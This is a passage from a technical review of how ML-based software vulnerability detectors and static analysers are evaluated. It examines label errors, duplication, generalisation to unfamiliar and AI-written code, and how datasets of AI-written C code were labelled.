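4. Label other code as safe, usually the unchanged functions in the same files.

VulDeePecker needs labels for code gadgets, so a label has to refer to particular statements. Suppose that somebody fixes the overflow in `greet`, the first example in this report, with this patch, where a minus sign marks a deleted line and a plus sign an added one:

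```diff
-    strcpy(buf, name);
+    snprintf(buf, sizeof(buf), "%s", name);
```

A script labelled a gadget vulnerable if it contained the deleted `strcpy` statement and safe otherwise. Li and colleagues then manually checked the gadgets labelled vulnerable, since a patch can also change harmless lines.

The method has no answer for a patch that only adds something, such as the null check missing from `save_user`:

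```diff
     char *copy = malloc(size);
+    if (copy == NULL) return NULL;
     int i = 0;
```

When a patch only adds lines, the vulnerable version contains no deleted or changed line for the script to find. Li and colleagues therefore used only NVD flaws whose patches deleted or changed lines, and the training data for SySeVR followed the same rule. This excluded flaws that were fixed just by adding a check from both the training and test sets. The published miss rates on NVD code don't cover such flaws, which is a serious gap if AI assistants tend to leave out checks. SARD could still supply some examples, because its labels don't depend on patches.

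Datasets with one label per function don't need to exclude fixes that only add lines, because an added line changes the function, and that is enough to label the older version vulnerable. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues mention such an exclusion. But this looser method also labels a function vulnerable if the fixing commit only tidied it up. *From Generalist to Specialist* (2024) points out the same problem in CVEfixes and CrossVul, two later datasets built from fixing commits.

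### Wrong labels

Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, measured how often these methods produce wrong labels. They drew 70 random samples labelled vulnerable from each of four datasets, and two of them independently compared each sample with the patch and the description of the flaw. The label was wrong for 20% of the samples from Devign, 46% from Big-Vul and 71% from D2A, whose labels depend on whether a static analyser's warning disappears after a bug fix. They found no errors in the Juliet samples. The "20% to 71%" that later papers often cite comes from these results.

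The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and the check was fairly lenient. Croft and colleagues asked only whether the changed code was relevant to the reported flaw, not whether anyone could exploit it, and they counted unclear cases as correct. Other estimates of the error rate are higher. *Direction for Detection* (2024) cites a review by Risse and Böhme that found 50% wrong labels in Devign and 61% in Big-Vul. *Data and Context Matter* (2025) reports that only about 25% of Big-Vul's labels are valid.

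Nearly half of the errors that Croft and colleagues found in Big-Vul came from commits that didn't fix the vulnerability, mostly in Chrome. The rest were refactoring, style changes and supporting edits in commits that did fix it. In Devign, whose creators had checked the commits by hand, irrelevant changes were the most common error.

The effect on a measured miss rate depends on what the detector does with the mislabelled samples. Let e be the share of samples labelled vulnerable that are actually safe, m the true miss rate, and g the share of those mislabelled samples that the detector flags. Then

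measured miss rate = (1 − e) × m + e × (1 − g).

In Big-Vul, e = 46%. If a detector misses 10% of real flaws and correctly flags only 5% of the mislabelled functions, its measured miss rate is 49%. If it flags 90% of the mislabelled functions instead, its measured miss rate matches the true 10%, but it has learned to flag harmless code.

The second case seems closer to what happens when the training and test data contain the same kinds of error. Croft and colleagues trained the detector LineVul on each dataset and tested it on the samples they had checked. With the original labels, every sample counted as vulnerable, so precision was 100%. With corrected labels, precision fell by 29% for Devign, 50% for Big-Vul and 80% for D2A, while recall didn't change significantly. The drop for Big-Vul is roughly what we would expect if the detector flagged mislabelled functions as readily as vulnerable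 ones. A better detector trained on clean data could look much worse on the same test.

Labels on supposedly safe code are sometimes wrong too, and these errors bias the measured miss rate in a more worrying way. "Safe" usually means only that nobody had reported a flaw. Croft and colleagues cite an earlier study by Croft that found at least twice as many latent flaws, meaning those still unreported when the data was labelled, as known ones. When a detector passes a latent flaw, the evaluation counts this as a correct answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a test set has 100 known flaws, of which the detector misses 15, and 200 latent ones, of which it misses 120. The true miss rate is 45%, but the measured rate is 15%. There is reason to expect a higher miss rate among latent flaws, because the wrong labels train the network to pass similar code.

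### Duplicates

If copies of a function appear in both the training and the test set, a detector can classify the test copy from memory. Croft and colleagues searched for samples with the same label that were identical or nearly so. They then measured LineVul with and without the test samples that had a duplicate in the training data. The miss rates here are 1 minus the recall that they reported:

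| Dataset | Wrong "vulnerable" labels | Duplicated samples | Miss rate with duplicates | Miss rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 46% | 17% | 23.5% | 23.8% |
| Devign | 20% | 10% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| D2A | 71% | 98% | 37.0% | 95.1% |
| Juliet | 0% | 84% | 5.5% | 20.1% |

Removing duplicates barely changes the results on Big-Vul but nearly quadruples the miss rate on Juliet. D2A has so many duplicates, an average of 57 copies of each unique function, that removing them almost eliminates LineVul's apparent ability to detect vulnerabilities.

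Juliet's miss rates are therefore not trustworthy, even though its labels are perfect. Big-Vul has only modest duplication, but its labels are poor. *From Generalist to Specialist* left out both Big-Vul and Devign because of their quality. Newer datasets such as PairVul and ReposVul filter the patches more strictly, and PrimeVul is stricter still. SVEN's manual labels are better, but *Direction for Detection* describes the dataset as small and unrepresentative.

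### Synthetic and production code in one test

Li and colleagues reported some of VulDeePecker's buffer-error results separately for the two sources of code, using only the hand-picked library calls:

| Test samples | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| SARD | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| NVD | 16.9% | 22.9% |
| Both together | 7.0% | 5.7% |

On production code, the detector's miss rate was more than three times as high and its false alarm rate nearly seven times as high. The NVD part of the test had only 266 samples. The published rates imply that about half were vulnerable, so the 16.9% miss rate represents roughly 23 misses. Sampling error alone would allow a true miss rate of about 11% to 24%, still well above the rate for SARD.

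Li and colleagues suspect that the network had too few NVD examples to learn from, since the training set contained about 18 times as many gadgets from SARD. They also argue that the combined result is the fairer measure, because in practice one would train on all the available data. That is a good reason to train on everything, but it doesn't justify testing on the mixture, because a team that screens production code gets the miss rate for production code, however well the detector does on test cases.

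The alternative explanation is that synthetic code is easier. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the programs to training and 20% to testing, so variants of the same template could end up in both sets. It isn't clear how many of their test cases came from Juliet, but it was the obvious source. Croft and colleagues found that LineVul's miss rate on Juliet was only 0.1% after they removed identical functions with conflicting labels, as Li and colleagues did with their gadgets. Without duplicates, the miss rate was 20.1%. LineVul is a different detector, so this doesn't show what VulDeePecker would have missed without near-copies, but VulDeePecker's 5.1% miss rate looks optimistic even for synthetic code.

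Cutting the SARD training data to the size of the NVD data could separate the explanations. If the miss rate on SARD stayed near 5%, a shortage of examples couldn't explain the gap. Li and colleagues didn't report such a test. SySeVR's later results show a similar gap between synthetic and real-world programs but don't establish its cause.

The two explanations also partly overlap. A shortage of NVD examples would hardly matter if SARD examples were a good substitute, because there were plenty of those. So even if the paper's explanation is right, a large supply of code from one source didn't prepare the network well for code from another. Both sources predate coding assistants, so the gap arose without any AI-written code.

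### What the datasets take for granted

Datasets built from patches contain only flaws that somebody noticed, reported and fixed, so they over-represent the kinds of flaw that people and their tools are good at finding. A flaw that crashes the program on odd input is likely to turn up in fuzzing and get a CVE number, whereas a subtle error in access control may go unnoticed for years. A miss rate measured on such data covers only flaws that people were able to find.

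The projects are also mature. Chrome, Linux and FFmpeg have experienced maintainers who review changes, which presumably removes many simple mistakes before they enter the project's history. A detector running in an editor screens code that nobody has reviewed yet, where crude mistakes may be more common. These could be easier to detect, so the difference doesn't necessarily make the published miss rates too low for unreviewed code.

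Most evaluations also assume that the training and test code come from one population. Zhou and colleagues shuffled each dataset and used 75% for training. Croft and colleagues describe a random split as standard practice. Such a split puts functions from the same project, with the same authors and coding conventions, in both the training and test sets. The resulting miss rate applies to other code of the same kind.

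Croft and colleagues tested whether detectors perform worse on code that is newer than their training data. They sorted three of the datasets by date, trained on the oldest 40% and tested on five later periods. LineVul's performance showed no significant decline as the gap in time grew. This is mildly reassuring about the age of training data, though with only five test periods per dataset, the test could easily miss a moderate decline. It also provides little evidence about a change from human to AI authors, because the data was collected before AI assistants were in wide use.

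Human authorship is the assumption researchers had the least reason to state. Juliet's last major version dates from October 2017, Zhou and colleagues published Devign in 2019, and Big-Vul ends with CVE entries from 2019. GitHub Copilot, the first widely used coding assistant, appeared as a preview in June 2021. The flawed code is older than the datasets, since someone had to write it, release it, find the flaw and fix it before a script could collect it. People wrote practically all of this code, apart from the output of template engines and similar tools.

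The collection date of a dataset mined today no longer guarantees that its code is human-written. *MegaVul* (2024) applies much the same method as Big-Vul to 992 repositories and has 17,380 vulnerabilities. It probably contains little AI-written code, because flaws take a long time to reach a CVE record. But assistants now write a large share of new code, and as flaws in that code receive CVE numbers, the same scripts will collect them.

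The scripts also won't record which samples are AI-written. Fan and colleagues list 21 fields for each Big-Vul entry, including the project, the CWE number and the commit message, but none for whether AI wrote the code. A researcher could keep the data human-written by taking only code from before mid-2021, but the dataset would become more outdated every year. With more recent code, the researcher would have to rely on agents' signatures in the commit history or on a classifier, and both can miss AI-written code.

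Adding AI-written code to the training data could introduce a new bias. The vulnerable samples in a newly mined dataset will often be old, human-written functions, because flaws take years to surface. The safe samples will include recent functions and repaired versions, a growing share of them AI-written. If AI-written code has recognisable patterns, a detector could learn to treat those patterns as a sign of safety. It would do well on a random split of the same data but then pass flawed code because it looks AI-written.

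## How detectors do on human-written code they have not seen

A random split tests a detector on code that closely resembles its training data. A team that adopts a detector usually runs it on different code, such as its own project, which is newer and written by other people. To imitate this, researchers train detectors on some projects, dates or datasets and test them on others. Miss rates above 80% are common in these tests. Some detectors miss almost nothing, but only because they flag nearly all code as vulnerable.

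If a detector's miss rate and false alarm rate add up to about 100%, its warnings on the test code are no more informative than random ones, even if its miss rate is only 5%. A detector that ignores the code and flags each sample with probability q misses 1 − q of the vulnerable samples and flags q of the safe ones, so its two rates add up to 100% for any q. For SySeVR's best result on its own data, the sum was 7%.

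### Earlier tests, 2020 to 2024

Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, collected 18,169 functions from Chromium and Debian's version of the Linux kernel. They called the dataset ReVeal. About 9% of its functions are vulnerable, according to labels derived from patches. The researchers ran existing detectors on this code, first with their original training data and then after retraining them on part of ReVeal:

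| Detector | Training data | Miss rate on ReVeal | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | NVD and SARD | 86.4% | 11.1% |
| VulDeePecker | ReVeal | 86.1% | 17.7% |
| SySeVR | NVD and SARD | 84.1% | 9.4% |
| SySeVR | ReVeal | 59.9% | 24.5% |
| Devign | FFmpeg and QEMU | 63.0% | 10.7% |
| Devign | ReVeal | 73.3% | 34.6% |

With the original training data, precision was around 10%, only slightly better than picking functions at random, since about 9% of them are vulnerable. Precision was this low even for Devign, whose training data came from real projects, so synthetic training code can't be the whole explanation.

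The retrained detectors were no longer tested on unfamiliar projects, because a random split put Chromium and Debian code in both the training and test sets. SySeVR's miss rate fell by 24 points to 60%, and the drop shows roughly how much the unfamiliar code had raised it. The remaining misses have other causes, such as the difficulty of real code and wrong labels. VulDeePecker's miss rate hardly changed.

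Chakraborty and colleagues blamed the training data as well as the models. After slicing and renaming, 67% of VulDeePecker's original samples and 62% of SySeVR's were duplicates, compared with about 26% of the samples in the ReVeal dataset after the same steps. Their own detector, also called ReVeal, combines a graph of the function with a training method that pushes vulnerable and safe examples apart. It missed 39.1% of the flaws, and 30.9% of its warnings were correct.

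Most datasets contain only the functions around a known fix, whereas a real scan covers a whole codebase. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues, 2024), by a different Chakraborty, introduced Real-Vul, a later dataset that takes the ten projects with the most flaws in Big-Vul and adds all their other functions. Its training set has the oldest 80% of the flaws, and its test set has the newest 20%. Only 1,110 of the roughly 914,000 test functions, or 0.12%, are known to be vulnerable.

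F1 scores fell by up to 91 points on this test, almost entirely because of false alarms. LineVul's miss rate fell from 16% on Big-Vul to 10%, but it raised more than 114,000 false alarms, and its precision fell from 96% to 1%. At that false alarm rate, its precision on Big-Vul would have been about 30%. The rest of the fall reflects how rare known flaws are in a full codebase. The 91-point drop was for DeepWukong, a graph-based detector. The new test was not the only cause, because the researchers had also replaced DeepWukong's synthetic training data with Big-Vul.

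The low miss rates are probably too optimistic. LineVul had trained on a random 80% of Big-Vul, which is also the source of Real-Vul's vulnerable functions, so its training data probably included many of the test flaws. When the researchers trained LineVul on Real-Vul's older code instead, it found no flaws. After they cut the safe training functions to the same number as the vulnerable ones, it missed just 1% of flaws, with a precision of 11%. The paper reports an AUC of 51% for that last test, but the accuracy and recall in the same row imply an AUC of at least 98%. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random vulnerable sample above a random safe one. The individual numbers may therefore be unreliable, though the large number of false alarms is hard to doubt.

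In PrimeVul, the problem was misses. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, merged Big-Vul with three similar datasets, removed duplicates and applied stricter labelling rules. They labelled a function vulnerable only if it was the sole function that the fix changed, or if the NVD's description of the flaw pointed to it. The newest tenth of the data served as the test set. They also matched vulnerable functions with their patched versions, keeping pairs that shared at least 80% of their text. StarCoder2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, had these results on the pairs:

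| Training data | Test data | Miss rate | False alarm rate on patched functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | Big-Vul | 22.8% | 44.2% |
| Big-Vul | PrimeVul | 98.2% | 1.4% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 89.5% | 9.4% |

By the measure above, both PrimeVul rows show performance close to chance. But pairs are a particularly hard test, because every safe sample is nearly identical to a vulnerable one. On the full PrimeVul test set, Ding and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 0.5% of safe functions were flagged. At that threshold, StarCoder2 trained on PrimeVul missed 89.6% of the vulnerable functions. Random flagging would have missed 99.5%, so the model did better than chance, but not nearly well enough for a useful screen. In a smaller model, the miss rate stayed around 90% however much extra weight vulnerable examples got in training.

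### Moving one detector between datasets

In Real-Vul the detectors flagged too much, and in PrimeVul too little. A study from KU Leuven helps explain how unfamiliar code can lead to either. Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, trained four detectors on each of four datasets and tested every version on all four. The datasets were Juliet, Devign, Big-Vul and ICVul, a newer collection that filters out suspicious commits. The table gives LineVul's miss rate followed by its false alarm rate, which can be worked out from the other published measures:

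| Trained on | Tested on Juliet | Tested on Devign | Tested on Big-Vul | Tested on ICVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | 6% / 3% | 34% / 65% | 22% / 75% | 25% / 76% |
| Devign | 5% / 95% | 45% / 24% | 19% / 93% | 1% / 99% |
| Big-Vul | 100% / 0% | 99% / 0% | 14% / 0% | 92% / 11% |
| ICVul | 78% / 12% | 19% / 82% | 28% / 63% | 24% / 76% |

When the training and test datasets differ, the two rates add up to between 89% and 111%, so LineVul did about as well as random flagging on every unfamiliar dataset. Its miss rate on these datasets mostly reflects how readily it flags code. The version trained on Devign, where 46% of the samples are vulnerable, missed only 1% of the flaws in ICVul because it flagged almost everything. The version trained on Big-Vul, where 6% are vulnerable, missed 92%. The miss rates alone would wrongly suggest that the first version generalises much better than the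 second.

LineVul did no better than chance on ICVul even when it was trained on ICVul, so unfamiliar code isn't the only problem. The four datasets also differ in several ways, including their projects, labelling methods and shares of vulnerable code, and Lu and Lagaisse point out that their experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

Lu and Lagaisse also built a more realistic test, VentiVul, from 200 flaws in Linux and Chromium that became public from May 2025 onwards. It includes the other functions in the affected files, so only 263 of its 13,326 functions, or 2%, are vulnerable. They ran LineVul and the ReVeal detector on it, each in four versions, one per training dataset. Miss rates ranged from 0% to 76%, and precision never exceeded 5.3%. LineVul trained on Devign missed nothing, but its precision was 2%, the same as flagging every function would give.

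The versions trained on Big-Vul did best overall. LineVul missed 65% of the vulnerable functions with a false alarm rate of about 18%, and ReVeal missed 76% with a false alarm rate of about 8%. Big-Vul contains a lot of Chromium and Linux code, so training on code from these projects may have helped. But LineVul flagged at least one vulnerable function for 76% of the Chromium flaws and none for any of the Linux flaws. Chromium is Big-Vul's largest source of vulnerable functions, so LineVul may have learned to associate Chromium's style of code with vulnerability. Separate false alarm rates for the two projects would help to check this.

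None of the trained detectors could distinguish more than 5.3% of the vulnerable functions from their patched versions. Lu and Lagaisse also tested four open-weight language models, two of them specialised in code, without training them further. The models missed between 54% and 99% of the 200 flaws. They date from June 2024 to April 2025, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

### New fixes, new projects and later dates

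Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, tried to separate some of the differences that other studies had combined. They assembled 8,065 pairs of vulnerable and patched C and C++ functions from PrimeVul and two other collections, TitanVul and VulGate. All the flaws belong to seven CWE types that concern memory and other resources. The 845 test pairs fall into four groups:

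- **Familiar code (398 pairs):** ordinary held-out pairs, including some whose fixes resemble fixes in the training data.
- **New fixes (178 pairs):** known CWE types, but with kinds of fix that don't occur in the training data.
- **New projects (148 pairs):** code from projects that are entirely absent from the training data, such as the database PostgreSQL.
- **Later dates (121 pairs):** flaws disclosed in 2024.

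No group contains a CWE type that is missing from the training data, so the study doesn't measure how detectors handle an entirely new kind of flaw. If a function is long, the detector receives only the lines that the patch changed and a few lines around them. This makes the task easier than in real use, where nobody knows in advance where the flaw is.

The researchers trained two models on this data: CodeBERT, the model behind LineVul, and the larger Qwen2.5-Coder. Their overall accuracy, meaning the share of functions they classified correctly, was 61.4% and 62.7%. Each pair has one vulnerable and one safe function, so

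accuracy = 1 − (miss rate + false alarm rate) / 2.

Both models therefore missed about 35% of the flaws. For CodeBERT, the published figures also allow a rough breakdown by group:

| Test pairs | Accuracy | Miss rate | False alarm rate on patched functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar code and new fixes | 65% | 30% | 40% |
| New projects | 52% | 46% | 51% |
| Later dates | 57% | 45% | 40% |

The miss rate was about half again as high on code from later dates, while the false alarm rate was unchanged. Both rates were higher on code from new projects. The miss rates for later dates and new projects were practically equal. Ievtushenko and colleagues describe the 45.5% for later dates as the highest of any group, but their accuracy and false alarm rate for new projects imply a miss rate of 45.9%. Accuracy fell most on new projects, as they conclude, but the 6-point gap between new projects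 and later dates could be chance, given so few pairs and a single training run.

CodeBERT classified both functions correctly in 39.5% of the familiar pairs, compared with 22.5% for new fixes, 19.8% for later dates and 18.9% for new projects. Coin flips would get 25% of pairs right, and Ievtushenko and colleagues take the lower figures as a sign that the model systematically misjudges the fix. The figures don't show this, because a detector gets a pair wrong whenever it gives both functions the same label, and near-identical functions often get the same label. For new projects, the published rates imply that CodeBERT got 28 pairs right and 23 backwards, and gave both functions the same label in the other 97. It usually failed to tell the two functions apart, but it didn't consistently get them backwards.

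The study's most striking result, a fall in accuracy of more than 35 points, comes from a different comparison. The researchers measured how far each test function lies from the training data. CodeBERT turns a function into a vector E(x), which they rescaled so that a few dominant directions didn't drown out the rest. The distance to the most similar training function n is then

d(x) = 1 − cos(E(x), E(n)).

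They sorted the test functions by this distance and divided them into ten equal groups. CodeBERT's accuracy fell from 83.4% in the nearest group to 47.9% in the farthest, and its false alarm rate on patched functions rose from 16.7% to 63.1%. If each group contains about as many vulnerable functions as patched ones, the miss rate rose from about 17% to about 41%.

Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy also fell on distant code, from 68.0% to 53.9%, but its average confidence barely changed, from about 81% to 78%. Anyone relying on the model's confidence to screen code would get little warning that the code was unfamiliar.

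Still, distance is a weak predictor of individual mistakes. If we pick one function that CodeBERT classified wrongly and one that it classified correctly, the misclassified one is farther from the training data only 59% of the time. Distance doesn't explain the differences between the groups very well either. Code from later dates was the farthest from the training data on average, but accuracy on it was no worse than on code from new projects.

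Detection also depends on the kind of flaw. CodeBERT missed 24% of out-of-bounds writes, 44% of use-after-free errors (where a program uses memory that it has already released) and 53% of double frees (where it releases the same memory twice). It missed a larger share of use-after-free errors than of out-of-bounds writes even though the two were about equally far from the training data and the training set had 1,636 use-after-free samples. Ievtushenko and colleagues suggest that such errors are hard to recognise in a short excerpt because the detector has to connect events in different places.

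### Surface cues

Part of the explanation is that detectors rely on words and patterns that merely tend to accompany flaws. The developers of SySeVR noticed this in their own errors. Tokens that are common in safe training code pull a detector towards "safe" and cause misses, while tokens that are common in vulnerable code cause false alarms. Library calls and their arguments led to many false alarms. The misses that they traced to `if` fit this pattern, since checks usually begin with it. Consider this invented fragment:

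```c
if (strlen(name) <= size)
    strcpy(copy, name);
```

The check is wrong when `copy` has room for `size` characters, because `strlen` doesn't count the zero byte at the end. A name of exactly `size` characters overflows the buffer by one byte. A detector that has learned to associate `if` with safe code could rate this code as safer than `strcpy` with no check, although both are vulnerable.

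Ievtushenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in false alarms. They ranked patched functions by how close each was to vulnerable training functions compared with safe ones. CodeBERT flagged 9.4% of the functions in the tenth ranked farthest from vulnerable code and 58.8% of those in the tenth ranked closest. New projects were the only group in which patched functions were, on average, closer to the centre of the vulnerable training data than to that of the safe data. The researchers attribute this to unfamiliar macros and coding conventions, which have nothing to do with whether the code is safe.

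A more direct test is to change how code is written without changing what it does. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) did this automatically to a set of test programs in *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*, and checked a sample by hand to confirm that the flaws were still there. The miss rate of a SySeVR detector rose from 9.9% to 68.1%, and its false alarm rate from 7.0% to 19.9%. The two higher rates add up to 88%, not far from the 100% expected from flagging code at random.

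On the rewritten programs, three detectors that take whole functions as input had an average miss rate about 21 points lower than SySeVR's, but their false alarm rate was about 19 points higher, so the sum of the two rates was nearly the same. After SySeVR was trained with a new method that included rewritten programs, its miss rate was 19.2% and its false alarm rate was 8.4%. Much of the drop in performance therefore came from unfamiliar ways of writing the code, not from harder flaws.

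Paired tests have since examined the opposite case, in which the text barely changes but the flaw disappears. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 gave the vulnerable function and its fixed version the same label in 96% of the PrimeVul pairs. Ding and colleagues conclude that such models decide mainly by textual similarity. Some of the pairs may be impossible to judge from one function alone, but that can't explain why detectors often change their answers after rewriting that doesn't affect security.

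### Whether the results extend to AI-written code

None of these studies set out to test AI-written code, but they make it plausible that detectors would have trouble with it. A change of project raised the miss rate by half, and rewriting the same programs raised it almost sevenfold. If assistants write familiar flaws in ways a detector hasn't seen, it could miss many of them. The 68.1% isn't an estimate for AI-written code, though, because automatic rewriting may produce code that neither people nor assistants would normally write.

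AI-written code might also be more familiar to a detector than much human-written code. Language models learn from large amounts of public code, including many of the projects in these datasets, and they often write code in the most conventional way. PostgreSQL, by contrast, has its own macros and memory functions, so a short function from an assistant could well be closer to a detector's training data than a PostgreSQL function by an experienced programmer. But an assistant editing an existing project tends to follow that project's conventions, so a detector could do poorly on an unusual project whether a person or an assistant writes the code.

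Researchers could check part of this by measuring how far AI-written functions lie from a detector's training data, which takes less than 5 milliseconds per function according to Ievtushenko and colleagues. This wouldn't fully answer the question, because distance predicts mistakes only weakly and being close to the training data doesn't always help. If flawed AI-written code looks tidy and conventional, its nearest neighbours in that data may be safe functions, which would make the detector more likely to label it safe.

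If AI-written code confuses detectors, their miss rate could rise or fall. LineVul missed either 1% or 92% of the flaws in ICVul, depending on its training data, and neither version did better than chance. A low miss rate on AI-written code would therefore be weak evidence that a detector works unless we also knew its false alarm rate on safe AI-written code.

A high miss rate on AI-written code would also need a comparison. Suppose a detector misses 30% of the flaws in familiar human-written code and 46% in AI-written code. The increase might not be due to AI authorship, because CodeBERT's miss rate rose by just as much when the only change was to new projects written by people. To isolate the effect of AI authorship, a test would also need human-written code from projects outside the training data.

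## How flaws in AI-written code are established, and how they differ

To measure a detector's miss rate on AI-written code, researchers need samples they know are vulnerable. For human-written code, most labels come from patches, which can arrive years after the code. Most AI-written code is too recent for that, and CVE records don't show whether an assistant wrote the flawed lines. Researchers therefore ask models for new programs, or collect code that developers have credited to an assistant, and then search it for flaws themselves. In the studies below, the share of code they label vulnerable ranges from 7% to 62%. Both the code and the method of finding flaws vary between studies, and the method greatly affects the share.

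### Labels from a model checker

Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024), in *How secure is AI-generated Code*, used the bounded model checker ESBMC to label 331,000 C programs written by nine language models. Their dataset, FormAI-v2, extends FormAI, which has 112,000 programs written by GPT-3.5-turbo. To get varied code, they combined one of 200 kinds of program, such as a QR code reader, with one of 100 styles, such as "relaxed", in each prompt. They kept only programs that compiled. Removing near-duplicates left 310,531 programs, averaging 86 lines each.

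ESBMC represents a run of a program as a sequence of states s_1, s_2 and so on. A state consists of the current position in the program and the values of all its variables. For runs of up to k states, the formula is:

I(s_1) ∧ T(s_1, s_2) ∧ … ∧ T(s_(k−1), s_k) ∧ (¬φ(s_1) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(s_k))

I(s_1) requires a valid starting state, each T requires a valid step from one state to the next, and φ is a safety property, such as "every array index is within bounds". Any values that make the whole formula true describe a run that breaks the property.

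For the original FormAI, ESBMC followed each loop for only one iteration, so a program whose flaw first appeared in the second iteration counted as safe. ESBMC still found flaws in 51% of the programs. For FormAI-v2, it searched longer and longer runs until it found a flaw, proved that there was none of the kinds it checks for, or used up 500 seconds. It found flaws in 62.1% of the programs, cleared only 8.3%, ran out of time on 27.0%, and hit errors on the remaining 2.7%.

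A model checker supplies an input that triggers the flaw, which makes its labels look more trustworthy than a static analyser's warnings. But the input can be anything that the variable types allow, and some of the findings are hard to call vulnerabilities. Tihanyi and colleagues give the example of a GPT-4 program that adds two numbers. ESBMC reported an integer overflow in the addition, which is real: 2147483647 + 1 comes out as −2147483648. An attacker gains nothing from this unless something important depends on the sum. ESBMC also reported two buffer overflows in the calls to `scanf`, the library function that reads the numbers. GPT-4's revised version, which the researchers say still has all three flaws, reads each number with a call like this:

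```c
scanf("%d", &number1);
```

A scanf call that writes one integer into a variable of the right size has no buffer to overflow. "Buffer overflow on scanf" makes up 28% of the 765,366 findings in FormAI-v2. Some of these will be real overflows, where a program reads text of unlimited length into a short array, but the count doesn't separate them from calls that only read an integer.

ESBMC also can't detect SQL injection, command injection, weak cryptography or design flaws such as a missing permission check. A "safe" label in FormAI-v2 rules out only the memory and arithmetic errors that ESBMC can express as formulas.

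### Labels from a vote among simple tools

Farhad and Dass took the code for LLMVul from real projects instead of prompting models to write programs. They searched the histories of public C and C++ repositories for commits credited to an AI assistant, and extracted 21,430 functions from 226 repositories. The functions date from November 2022 to September 2026. About 89% come from commits with a co-author tag that the assistant adds automatically. The rest were identified by a developer's remark, such as "generated with ChatGPT". Claude Code accounts for two thirds of the functions, and one project, Serial Studio, supplies 29%.

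Farhad and Dass labelled each function by running the static analyser Semgrep, Flawfinder and a set of 54 text patterns. A function counts as vulnerable if at least two of the three flag it and as safe if none does. This gave 1,540 vulnerable functions (7.2%) and 17,211 safe ones. Another 2,679 were flagged by only one of the three, so they left these out of the labelled data.

All three methods depend heavily on recognising risky function calls, so they tend to agree for the same reason. In `save_user`, the earlier example with three flaws, the call to `strcpy` would probably be enough for a "vulnerable" label, even with a correct length check added. Replacing `strcpy` with a safe call would leave the overflowing copy loop in place, but the label would probably change to "safe" or "uncertain" because the loop calls no function.

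Two kinds of buffer error make up 63% of the vulnerable functions in LLMVul, and another 27% fall under a general category for dangerous functions. Only 45 functions, or 3%, are labelled as integer overflows. VulDeePecker builds its code gadgets around library calls, which these tools also check for flaws, so LLMVul could overstate how well such a detector works.

Farhad and Dass checked 100 of the flagged functions by hand. They agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. They don't report how many of the 100 had real flaws. They sampled only flagged functions, so the check also gives no estimate of how many flaws remain among the 17,211 "safe" ones.

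### Labels from human reviewers

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many flaws such tools miss. Its 1,080 code samples, ten for each of 108 tasks, came from an earlier study in which GPT-4o criticised and revised its own code. The tasks came from a benchmark, and each was designed to provoke one particular weakness. One reviewer checked every sample for that weakness, and a second independently checked one sample per task, with an inter-rater agreement (kappa) of 0.94. They found 39% of the samples vulnerable.

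The same samples had already gone through CodeQL and Semgrep. The false alarm rates here follow from the published recall and precision:

| | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 66% | about 11% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 46% | about 32% | 52% |
| Flagged by both | 70% | about 6% | 76% |

Semgrep passed 60% of the samples as secure, close to the reviewers' figure of 61%, but only because its many misses and many false alarms cancelled out. A study that reports only the share of AI-written code that a tool flagged could therefore give a plausible figure even if the tool was wrong about many individual samples.

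Requiring both tools to agree left 70% of the flaws undetected. LLMVul uses different tools and other languages, but it also requires agreement, so its "safe" functions may well contain many undetected flaws. Suppose a vote among tools finds 30 of 100 real flaws, and a learned detector catches 27 of those 30 but only 14 of the other 70. The detector's miss rate would be 10% when measured against the vote, but 59% when measured against all the real flaws. The evaluation would also count the 14 extra catches as false alarms.

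Manual review has limits too. Firouzi and Ghafari judged each sample only for the weakness its task targets, so a "secure" sample can contain a different flaw. Manual review also takes too long for datasets the size of FormAI-v2. The 39% figure is for tasks that benchmark designers chose for being easy to get wrong.

### The figures from "Broken by Default"

Farhad and Dass also cite *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) as finding that six static analysis tools together detected 7.6% of formally proven flaws and missed 97.8%. These figures add up to more than 100% because they are shares of different things. Semgrep and the Python checker Bandit flagged 19 of 250 AI-written programs (7.6%). All six tools together missed 88 of the 90 flaws that the theorem prover Z3 had confirmed (97.8%). Blain and Noiseux contribute to the confusion by attributing the 7.6% to all six tools in their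 abstract, although the other four ran only on the C programs or on the 90 confirmed cases.

The 97.8% also depends on what Z3 proved. The typical finding is a memory request like this one:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

COBALT, the analyser behind the study, uses Z3 to check whether any 32-bit value of n makes n × sizeof(int) smaller than n. The value 2^30 + 1 does, because the product, 2^32 + 4, doesn't fit in 32 bits and wraps around to 4. The program then reserves 4 bytes for about a billion integers, and writing to them overflows the buffer. On an ordinary 64-bit system, however, `sizeof` produces a 64-bit number, so the product doesn't wrap and the program requests about 4 gigabytes. A tool that doesn't flag this line may therefore be right on most current machines.

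Blain and Noiseux triggered runtime faults in six of seven selected programs, using test programs that they wrote around the AI-written code, so some of the flaws are certainly real. But Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, the company behind COBALT, and the 97.8% miss rate is for a set of flaws selected by COBALT itself. It therefore isn't a good estimate of the share of exploitable flaws in AI-written code that static analysers miss.

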